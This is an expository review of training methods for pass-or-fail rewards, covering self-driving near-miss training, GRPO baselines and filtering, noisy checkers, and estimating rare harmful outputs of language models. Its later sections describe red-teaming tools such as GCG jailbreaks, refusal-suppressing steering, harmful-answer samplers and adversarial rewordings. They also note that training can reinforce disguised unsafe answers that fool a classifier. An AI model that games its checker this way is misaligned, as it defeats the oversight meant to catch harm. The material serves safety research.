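Recent work on training tends to choose informative situations instead of estimating an exactly weighted gradient. The 2026 Michigan Engineering article reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a self-driving car's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. Near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulation. CCAT's *Self-driving cars*, a summary from the transport research centre that helped fund the study, says the method generates such situations and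 prioritizes them. Neither account gives the crash rates behind the 90%, so the improvement is hard to compare with other results.

When episodes are sampled from the current policy, crashes alone give the correct gradient on average. Liu and Feng's 2022 argument that crashes are not enough, because the gradient needs both penalties and rewards, is too strong for this case. It applies better to stored data from other drivers. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, so a car trained only on crash records could learn that braking is dangerous. Near misses show that braking also prevents crashes.

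A near miss still counts as a pass, so the result alone gives little information about what the car did right. If a dangerous situation ends in a crash once in 1,000 times, subtracting the average outcome leaves each near miss with about a thousandth of a crash's weight in the gradient estimate. Near misses may be most useful as starting points for new episodes, because episodes that begin in dangerous situations fail more often and the car's next few actions can decide the outcome.

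*Curriculum* methods choose situations by how much the driver can currently learn from them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates hostile traffic and adjusts the choice of scenes during training. Its driver reached the target crash rate after 564,274 steps, compared with about 950,000 for ordinary adversarial training. Standard methods that replay stored scenes never reached it. The 1.68-fold speed-up is much smaller than the thousandfold reductions in testing, but ordinary adversarial training was already producing dangerous scenes.

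Sampling more episodes can also reduce the noise. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several vehicles train a shared policy, and a roadside server samples a few extra episodes to make the combined gradient less noisy. The paper attributes much of that noise to accident scenarios that a single vehicle rarely explores.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, correct an existing driving policy without retraining all of it. They first identify the states from which the policy will stay safe indefinitely. Among the remaining states, they look for those from which some other sequence of actions could bring the car back to safety. A small additional network learns to correct the steering and speed only in these recoverable states, and the original policy's output is unchanged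 everywhere else. This addresses the seesaw problem, because a correction in one region cannot change behaviour in another.

The training signal is also more informative than a pass-or-fail result. An episode scores βⁿ if the car returns to a safe state after n steps, where β is slightly below 1, and 0 if it reaches an unsafe state first. Faster recoveries therefore score higher, and training concentrates on states where the choice of action affects the outcome.

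In 1,708 simulated urban scenes, the edited policy had 48% fewer safety incidents than the original. The theory guarantees recovery from every recoverable state, but it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the two sets of states are known exactly. In practice, neural networks estimate both sets, and an error near the boundary can leave the correction off when it is needed.

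## Language models trained on a pass-or-fail verdict

When a language model is trained on pass-or-fail verdicts, each answer to a prompt is one episode. A checker scores the whole answer 1 or 0, and every token in it shares that score. Most published studies train models to be correct rather than safe, so the checker typically compares a final number with the known solution or runs a program against a set of tests.

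The mathematics is the same for safety. A checker that returns 1 when an answer contains no dangerous instructions gives the estimator the same kind of pass-or-fail result as a maths checker, and p is the probability of passing in both cases. The experimental results are harder to apply to safety because they come mostly from problems that the model often fails, while a model in safety training may already pass 99% of the time on most prompts.

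### A group as its own baseline

Each prompt has its own p, and the goal of training is to raise the average p over all prompts. A single constant baseline would be too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. A critic can estimate p for each prompt, but it is often as large as the model being trained. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) dropped the critic. They sampled several answers to the same prompt and set each answer's baseline to the average reward of the others, a method called *leave-one-out*.

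Suppose k of n answers pass. A passing answer has k − 1 passes among the other n − 1, so its verdict minus its baseline is

1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1) = (n − k)/(n − 1)

For a failing answer, the difference is −k/(n − 1). This difference, called the *advantage*, multiplies the answer's score. The estimate stays exactly unbiased because the baseline depends only on other, independent answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

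The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean of all n verdicts, including the answer's own, and then divides by their standard deviation. Including the answer's own verdict breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action it scores. The damage is trivial, because the result is always (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out advantage, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show. A slightly larger step size makes up for it. The division has a much larger effect, as the advantages for n = 8 suggest:

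| Passes out of 8 | Leave-one-out: pass | Leave-one-out: fail | GRPO: pass | GRPO: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Estimating p from seven other answers adds little noise. For choices that do not affect the verdict, such as wording, the noise is 8/7 of what it would be with the exact p. With groups of two, which leave only one other answer to estimate p from, the noise is twice what it would be with the exact p.

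Another drawback of large groups is that a fixed sampling budget covers fewer prompts, which adds noise because different prompts give different gradients. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one answer to each of B prompts with eight answers to each of B/8 prompts, using equally good baselines for both. Eight answers per prompt consistently gave the noisier gradient on a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single answer has no group from which to compute a baseline, and the baselines in this test came from eight extra answers per prompt.

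### Groups that all agree

If all n answers pass or all n fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. The probability of such a *uniform* group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass probability | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A model that answers a prompt safely 99% of the time therefore learns nothing from 12 groups out of 13 when n is 8. The leave-one-out estimate is still correct on average with these zeros included, but sampling the groups that produce them wastes computing time. In the setup of *Selective Rollout* (2026), sampling the answers took about 95% of training time.

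Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 would be uniform on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that another model had attempted 64 times each. They go too far in calling the 11% of problems with 0 or 64 passes silent at any group size, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

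The standard deviation of the verdicts in a group is D = √(k(n − k))/n. Averaging advantage times score over the group, without the division, gives

D² · (average score of passing answers − average score of failing answers)

With GRPO's division, D² becomes D. Bay and Yearick prove this for any mixed group and any number of parameters.

The difference between the average scores has the same expected value in both cases. In a large group D² approaches p(1 − p), which gives ∇p, as in the covariance formula for the safety indicator. GRPO's update instead approaches

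∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

So GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average pass rate. For a single prompt with a large group of episodes, the division scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so R doesn't change. Across prompts, it changes how much each one counts. A percentage point gained at p = 5% or 95% counts 2.3 times as much as one gained at 50%.

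The group size in GRPO affects the objective as well as the noise. Suppose an update raises one prompt's pass rate from 5% to 6% and lowers another's from 50% to 48%. The average pass rate falls, but GRPO's objective with very large groups rises, because it weights the gain by 4.6 and the loss by 2. With groups of 8, the weights are only about 2.5 and 1.9, and the objective falls.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, for very large groups on Big-Math, prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with n = 8, these prompts contributed 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

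Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, find no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain pass rate. Both have the same optimum when there is a single prompt, or when there are many and the model is flexible enough to pass them all. The choice matters when raising the pass rate on some prompts lowers it on others, as happens in practice.

The division can also destabilise training. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, found that when nearly all rewards are the same, the tiny standard deviation inflates the gradient, and leaving out the division makes training steadier. When rewards varied more, training worked with or without the division. A nearly safe model passes almost every episode, so its rewards are nearly all the same.

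### Prompt weights and baselines

Decugis and colleagues separate the two effects by writing the advantage as c(p) · (G − b). The factor c(p) sets how much each prompt counts, so it changes the expected update. The baseline b changes only the noise, apart from its effects on exploration and the Adam optimiser. Integrating c over p gives the objective. The table compares four choices, with weights shown relative to that of a prompt with a 50% pass rate.

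| Objective for each prompt | c(p) | Weight at 5% | Weight at 95% | Weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (leave-one-out) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO, large groups) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5 |
| log p | 1/p | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −log(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p) | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

Davis and Recht show that sampling answers and training only on those that pass comes close to optimizing the log p objective. Researchers working on reasoning often use weights like these because they want models to solve hard problems. The last row suits safety better if cutting failures from 2% to 1% is worth as much as cutting them from 20% to 10%, but it puts the most weight on prompts where failures are rarest and the estimates are noisiest.

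Decugis and colleagues tested such weights on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, training on the plain pass rate helped easy problems most and made extra attempts less useful. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts fell roughly as k^(−0.39) before training and k^(−0.34) after it. With an advantage that gave hard prompts more weight, the exponent stayed at −0.39. On a programming benchmark, weights that concentrated the update on problems with pass rates of 25% to 40% gave the best pass@100.

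The final method, FADE, moves this concentration point as the average pass rate rises and puts more weight on failures when the model's answers become too predictable. It beat the best fixed weights at every k tested. The relevant quantity for safety is usually the probability that all k answers pass, which is pᵏ for each prompt, so a weight that improves pass@k may not improve safety.

Some methods meant only to reduce noise also change c. *BNPO* (2025) divides by a Beta density, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and refits it to the pass rates during training. GRPO's division is the special case with both parameters fixed at 3/2, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *BNPO* shows that suitable parameters lower the variance. But the divisor depends on p, so refitting it also changes the objective during training.

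A better baseline avoids this problem. The best constant baseline is an average of the verdicts weighted by each answer's squared score, which takes a lot of computation to find for every answer. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) weights the verdicts by answer length instead, which is reasonable if all tokens have similar scores. If half the answers pass and the failures are twice as long, weighting by length lowers the baseline from 1/2 to 1/3 and reduces the mean squared norm of the gradient estimate by 11%. Each answer's baseline must leave out that answer. Otherwise the advantages of long answers shrink more than those of short ones, which biases the gradient.

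When the answers come from an older version of the model, each one has an importance weight, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that the best baseline also depends on those weights.

### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. The paper trains a 32-billion-parameter model with 512 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt, adding its changes to GRPO one at a time. Four other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 42%, and discarding uniform groups then raised it to 50%.

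The filter replaces uniform groups, which contribute zero to the gradient, with mixed groups from new prompts. This makes the expected gradient longer without changing its direction. If 44% of groups are uniform, the gradient becomes 1.8 times as long, and the algorithm samples 1.8 times as many groups for each update. The filter therefore acts much like a larger batch with a larger step, so a fair test would give unfiltered training the same number of samples.

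*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) isolated the filter's effect better by using the same loss and clipping rules for both methods. The filtered runs sampled 384 prompts at a time for a training batch of 128. The table gives average accuracy over the paper's mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with DAPO's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6% | 40.1% |
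| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 48.4% |

These differences are much smaller than DAPO's eight points, and one is negative. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter improved the training objective but not accuracy. The paper's suggested explanation, that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave the bad ones, cannot be right because DAPO discards whole groups of answers.

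Other results are more favourable to filtering. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that dropping uniform groups from the batch without replacing them raised final performance. Filtering can also stop other terms in the loss, such as an entropy bonus, from acting on groups with no signal. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that this reduced instability on hard problems, but training still became unstable when rare successes appeared.

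Whether filtering changes the objective depends on what replaces the discarded groups. If the model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, a safe answer should have an average advantage of 0.05. In the mixed groups of 8 that the filter keeps, its average leave-one-out advantage is 0.166, more than three times as large. Only 30% of safe answers end up in such groups, so counting the discarded groups as zeros gives the correct average of 0.30 × 0.166 = 0.05.

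If the algorithm resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, those zeros disappear. A prompt at 99% then counts 13 times as much as before, while a prompt at 50% counts almost the same. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in mixed groups are biased and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

Dropping prompts changes the objective more directly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports better final performance from dropping prompts once their pass rate reaches 90%. This makes sense for mathematics, where effort is better spent on harder problems, but in safety training it would drop prompts that the model still answers unsafely one time in ten.

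### Steering the pass rate

Several methods try to avoid sampling uniform groups. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts a prompt's pass rate from the model's record on other prompts before sampling any answers. *Selective Rollout* uses the similarity of unfinished answers to predict whether a group will be uniform. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) samples a few pilot answers and gives the rest of the budget to prompts with mixed results, without changing the objective. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the number of answers in a similar way and matches or beats GRPO with substantially less computation.

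*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also gives difficult prompts more samples. It argues that DAPO, with its fixed group size, keeps discarding the hardest prompts and so trains mainly on those of medium difficulty. Unfiltered GRPO has the same weakness, since it gets no signal from the groups DAPO discards.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the pass rate itself and aims for 50%. Four criteria are highest at that rate: the chance that a group is mixed, the number of pairs of one passing and one failing answer in a group of eight, the entropy of the verdict, and the average squared advantage. All four ignore the scores, so they do not measure R. For the robot with the lamp, with the mean as its baseline, R is lowest when about a third of episodes are safe and only slightly higher when half are.

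Their method works on groups of eight answers:

1. Discard the group if it has 0 or 8 passes, and train on it as usual otherwise.
2. If it has 1 or 2 passes, save the opening part of a passing answer. If it has 6 or 7, save the opening part of a failing one.
3. Have the model write eight new continuations from the saved opening, and train only on the new tokens.
4. Lengthen or shorten future openings to keep the pass rate of the continuations near 50%.

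In a mathematics run, 27% of the continued groups were uniform, compared with 51% in ordinary training. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best score in half the time and peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the baseline. A 32-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's level 1.55 times as fast. Each score averages eight evaluations of the same checkpoint, so the results do not measure variation between training runs.

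The number of mixed groups does not fully explain the gain. In the mathematics run, training with fixed-length openings had more mixed groups per update than training with adjustable-length openings (85 against 80), but it took 131 updates to converge, compared with 110 for adjustable-length openings and 211 for ordinary training.

This method also changes the objective, because the model trains from half-finished answers. The failing openings could help with safety by teaching the model to recover from a bad start, much as training from near misses does for a self-driving car. But the model may still make bad starts as often as before, because the tokens in the saved openings receive no gradient.

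A simpler way to get mixed groups is to make the sampling more random. In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) let a model choose from a wider range of tokens as training progressed. The average gain over three runs was 1.8 percentage points, but the share of mixed groups did not clearly explain it. They point out that a sampler can produce more mixed groups just by failing more often. In safety training, those extra failures might be ones the model would hardly ever produce at its normal settings.

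### Checkers that make mistakes

So far the verdict has been correct, but tests miss bugs and a model acting as judge can be fooled. Suppose the checker passes a fraction t of good answers and a fraction f of bad ones. The probability that it passes an answer is then

f + (t − f) · p

The gradient of this probability is (t − f)∇p. If the error rates stay fixed and t exceeds f, mistakes shorten the expected gradient without changing its direction. If t equals f, the expected gradient is zero, and if f is larger, training makes the model worse.

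In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold for GRPO and call the difference J. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that when J is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but takes longer to get there.

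The slowdown can be severe for a safe model. Suppose a checker passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and most of the noise comes from choices that do not affect the verdict. Training at p = 50% then needs about twice as many answers as with a perfect checker. At p = 99% it needs about 20 times as many, because more than nine in ten of the answers that the checker rejects are good. At this p, 60% of groups of eight answers receive mixed verdicts, compared with 8% with a perfect checker. A filter that removes groups with identical verdicts would therefore keep many groups that look mixed only because the checker made a mistake.

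The theory's weak point is its assumption that error rates stay fixed. Suppose nine-tenths of unsafe answers are blunt and always caught, and one-tenth are disguised and always pass. At first, f is 0.1. Training removes the blunt answers but reinforces the disguised ones, so f rises towards 1 and J falls to zero or below. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates can drift as the model changes. The eventual outcome then depends on which mistakes the checker makes, and it cannot be predicted from J at the start of training.

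### Is noise the bottleneck for a strong model?

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that gradient variance is not a practical concern when training starts from a strong language model. Such a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, and a token chosen with high probability has a small score. They tested this with PPO by varying how much the algorithm relies on its critic instead of the final reward. Relying on the critic reduces variance but adds bias. The version with the most variance and the least bias earned the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as they relied more on the critic.

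The test shows that, in that setting, the bias added by noise reduction did more harm than the noise it removed. It does not show that noise was harmless, because bias and variance changed together. The paper's leave-one-out baseline reduces variance without adding bias, and it consistently beat PPO. The rewards were also graded scores from a model of human preferences. Such scores differ between almost any two answers, so groups of answers with identical rewards were not a problem.

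Later measurements found a lot of noise in pass-or-fail training. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, measured the ratio of signal to noise, the inverse of R, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The ratio was much lower for GRPO than for training on written solutions throughout training. GRPO still improved steadily with the AdamW optimiser. With Muon, an optimiser that gives strong and weak directions in the update equal size, accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. How much the noise harms training can therefore depend on the optimiser.

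Sampling more answers per prompt helps up to a point. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) is one of the few studies on a topic close to safety, although its rewards include graded judgements. On one moderation task, the score rose from 0.17 with 8 answers per prompt to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with 32 answers and then levelled off. *SALT* (2026) reports that the gradients of different answers lie mostly in a few shared directions, so each extra answer adds less independent information, which may explain such plateaus.

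*Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide when to act and when to abstain. Sampling more randomly, using groups of 16 instead of 8, and training longer reduced the share of uniform groups, which provide no gradient signal, from about 15 in 16 to 3 in 16. Performance on new examples stayed in the same range, so a lack of gradient signal was evidently not what limited the model.

A strong starting model reduces only part of the noise. Pretraining can make the scores smaller, but it also brings p close to 1 on safety prompts. There, R rises about tenfold each time the failure rate drops tenfold, as it did for the robot with the lamp when the mean was the baseline.

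## Rare harmful outputs from a language model

When a model rarely gives harmful answers, ordinary training samples few of the answers it should correct. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers contains a harmful one. A batch as large as DAPO's, with 512 groups of 16, contains 0.8 harmful answers on average, and 44% of such batches contain none.

Models that have had safety training often still have failures this rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five such models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers per request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When its answers were sampled randomly, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest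 of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples it. Otherwise the probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other answers. The paper's method, RePULSe, adds a second language model that learns to produce bad answers, and trains the first model to make those answers less likely.

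### The update

A reward model gives each answer a score r, which is low for bad answers. The second model, the sampler, tries to match this distribution:

P_bad(τ) ∝ P(τ) · e^(−βr(τ))

Here P(τ) is the probability that the model in training gives answer τ, and β sets how much extra weight low-scoring answers get. Suppose harmless answers score 5, harmful ones score −5 and β is 1. Each harmful answer then gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a harmless one, which raises a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to 69%.

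Each update moves the parameters along

E[(r − b) · S] − α · E_bad[S]

The first term is the usual score-function estimator with a leave-one-out baseline. The second lowers the log-probability of answers drawn from P_bad, and α sets its strength.

The second term has a simple meaning if P_bad contains only harmful answers in their natural proportions, like the ideal distribution for counting crashes. Since ∇(1 − p) = (1 − p) · E[S | harmful],

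E[S | harmful] = ∇log(1 − p)

The update therefore raises −log(1 − p), the objective that gives the most weight to prompts with rare failures. The exponential version instead lowers the logarithm of the average of e^(−βr). Zhao and colleagues found that the exponential version worked better, probably because a hard cut-off gives the sampler no training signal when no sampled answer falls below it.

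Subtracting a penalty from the reward of bad answers gives the same expected update without a sampler. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be 10,000α and would apply to one answer in 10,000. A good sampler replaces this rare, large update with frequent small ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objective, the average reward of the worst-scoring share of answers. This objective has the same problem if the samples come from the model itself, because with a share of 0.01%, 9,999 answers out of 10,000 contribute nothing.

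Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad answers, using the average reward of those answers as the baseline. This reinforced every bad answer that scored above the baseline, so the model soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst.

### How the samples are weighted

The sampler matches P_bad only approximately, so RePULSe corrects its answers with importance weights. For each prompt, it draws K answers from the sampler, whose distribution is Q, and gives each one the weight

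w = P(τ) · e^(−βr(τ)) / Q(τ)

It then divides each weight by the sum of all K weights, because the constant that makes P_bad add up to 1 is unknown. The division introduces bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

The bias can be large because K was only 4 or 5 in the main experiments. Suppose half the sampler's answers are harmful and K is 4. Then one set in 16 contains no harmful answers, but its weights still add up to 1, so the whole penalty falls on harmless answers. If the model in training were its own sampler and gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 99.96% of sets would have this problem. A larger K or a better sampler reduces the bias, but averaging over more updates does not remove it.

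A sampler that misses a whole kind of failure causes a different error, because the weights cannot correct for answers that never appear. The same problem arose with the pendulum that could fall to either side. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the sampler with an objective that heavily penalises giving a low probability to any answer that is common under P_bad. They adapted the training method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al.).

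A simpler method raised the sampler's probability for every answer in proportion to its weight. If all K answers were identical, the update made that answer even more likely, and the sampler could keep repeating it. The chosen method subtracts a second term, which cancels the update in that case. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this term works like a baseline and helps prevent the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described.

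### Experiments with small models

The first test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. An answer counted as bad if it contained a word from a short list, mostly swear words. With answers this short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of a bad answer exactly.

PPO and leave-one-out training reduced that probability quickly at first, then made almost no further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. However, the test did not reward sensible text, and the trained model typically completed the prompt with phrases such as "member member". With a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the answers became more natural, and RePULSe still gave fewer bad answers at a similar average return.

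The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some written to provoke harmful answers and some ordinary.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score of a bad answer | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
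| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

The baselines were PPO, leave-one-out training with and without an extra penalty on low scores, and a version of RePULSe that sampled from the model being trained instead of a learned sampler. RePULSe needs samples from two models, so it made half as many updates with the same total number of samples. It still gave the best tradeoff between average return and the rate of bad answers in both settings, although in the first setting its advantage appeared only at low rates of bad answers. The comparison with the version that had no learned sampler is the most informative, because it suggests that the learned sampler itself helped.

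The test sets were small for failures this rare. Zhao and colleagues also compared the worst 0.01% of answers in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second, percentages they chose so that these answers would have scores similar to those of the bad answers. If failures were about that rare, a test of 50,000 answers in the first setting contained only about five, so the comparison depends on averaging over the ten runs.

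They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depended on training almost to convergence. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer, and baselines with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues also expect a safer starting model to make the sampler harder to train, because such a model produces few bad answers to learn from. A sampler would be most useful in that situation, but these experiments leave it largely untested. A capable sampler would also be dangerous if stolen or leaked, since it is trained to give harmful answers.

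### Failures the sampler misses

A sampler learns to find the failures that its reward model recognises, but it may miss some of them. RePULSe partly remedies this because its sampler's target, P_bad, changes with the model. Once training suppresses one kind of failure, the remaining kinds make up a larger share of P_bad, so the sampler should move towards them. In limited tests, a target fixed at the original model's distribution worked worse.

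Angell and colleagues use a different kind of sampler to measure failure rates. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make the model less likely to refuse, and correct the results with importance weights. To stop the weights from becoming extreme, they either mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's or return to the original model after the first few tokens. In the second case, every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. They report estimating failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

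The reference values are unreliable when the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Each comes from 10,000 plain samples, which at that rate contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests with no observed failure, so the remaining reference values are about 58% too high on average.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a separate sampler altogether. Their method works as follows:

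1. Start many answers to the same prompt, all with equal weight.
2. Pause after a few tokens and group the unfinished answers that seem likely to end in similar ways.
3. Copy answers in small groups and drop some in large ones, then divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue writing, repeat the regrouping, and finally add up the weights of the harmful answers.

Every token comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm groups the answers, but good grouping reduces the noise. The best versions group by the model's internal activations early on and by the classifier's score later.

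Liu and colleagues prove that a perfect sampler for one definition of harm never produces the extra failures that a broader definition adds. They then tested real samplers on toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model. Without drawing new samples, they lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure. The table gives failures per 100,000 stories.

| Score that counts as toxic | Plain sampling, about a million stories | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered sampler | Weighted ensemble |
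|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

With the broadest definition of failure, both samplers missed about 60% of the failures. In principle, mixing in the original model ensures that every answer can still be sampled and keeps the estimate unbiased, but a limited number of samples may contain very few of the failures that the broader definition adds.

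The weighted ensemble is still noisy. On another story prompt, with a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000, each run used 14,336 samples. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000 for the best version of the ensemble, 3.7 for the steered sampler and 4.3 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Plain sampling would give 2.9. For the same precision, the ensemble would therefore need about half as many samples as plain sampling, and the other two methods would need more than plain sampling. The steered sampler's result disagrees with the savings that Angell and colleagues report, so the benefit of steering probably depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

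### When false alarms outnumber failures

The classifier that labels answers as harmful also makes mistakes, and at low failure rates its false alarms can outnumber the true failures. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million answers from a model that fails once in 10,000 times, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flagged answers are harmless, and the measured failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.01%.

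The classifier's error rates, if fixed, do not change the direction of the expected gradient, according to the formula of Rad and colleagues. But if most of the noise comes from choices that do not affect safety, training needs about 130 times as many answers as it would with a perfect classifier.

Subtracting the expected false alarms from the measured rate does not help much. If the estimate of the false-alarm rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected failure rate is off by 11 times the true failure rate. Reducing this error to about a tenth of the true failure rate would require measuring the false-alarm rate on roughly 100 million harmless answers with reliable labels.

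Checking the flagged answers again is more practical. In this example, a careful reviewer would read about 112 flagged answers for each real failure found. The review removes false alarms but does not find the 10% of harmful answers that the classifier missed.

A learned sampler can make false alarms more common because it learns to produce low-scoring answers, whether or not they are harmful. On ordinary prompts, the RePULSe sampler tended to produce nonsense. Zhao and colleagues set their score thresholds low enough that most answers below them were plainly bad, accepting that they would miss some harmful ones. But the thresholds affect only the evaluation, and the training update uses the score itself, so nonsense can still take up samples meant for harmful answers.

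A rate of 1% overestimates false alarms on clear refusals. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, the classifier flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's roughly 2.6 million answers to about 257 of the 313 requests. The false-alarm rate on answers like these must therefore be around one in a million or lower. False alarms are probably more common on borderline answers. Angell and colleagues argue that efficient sampling becomes more valuable as classifiers become more expensive, because it reduces the number of classifications each estimate needs.

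Failures that the classifier misses are harder to deal with. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the classifier fails to detect. The classifier's score would not steer a sampler that relies on it toward those answers.

### The same request in other words

A low failure rate on one prompt may not hold for a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million for the original and 28% for the worst rewrite, about two million times higher.

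The tiny estimates are far too low for 10,000 plain samples to confirm, and picking the worst of 25 rewrites favours overestimates. But in plain sampling, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer attempts.

Angell and colleagues estimate the distribution of failure rates over many prompts instead of relying on one. If a share F of prompts has a failure rate below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new prompts reaches it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. Because the split was random, rewrites of the same request probably appeared in both parts. The test shows that the forecast works for more prompts of the same kind, but users may ask about new subjects or search for weaknesses.

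### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

Another approach treats the prompt as random and includes every kind of input the model might meet, even very unlikely ones. The failure probability may then be too small to estimate by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four ways to estimate such probabilities.

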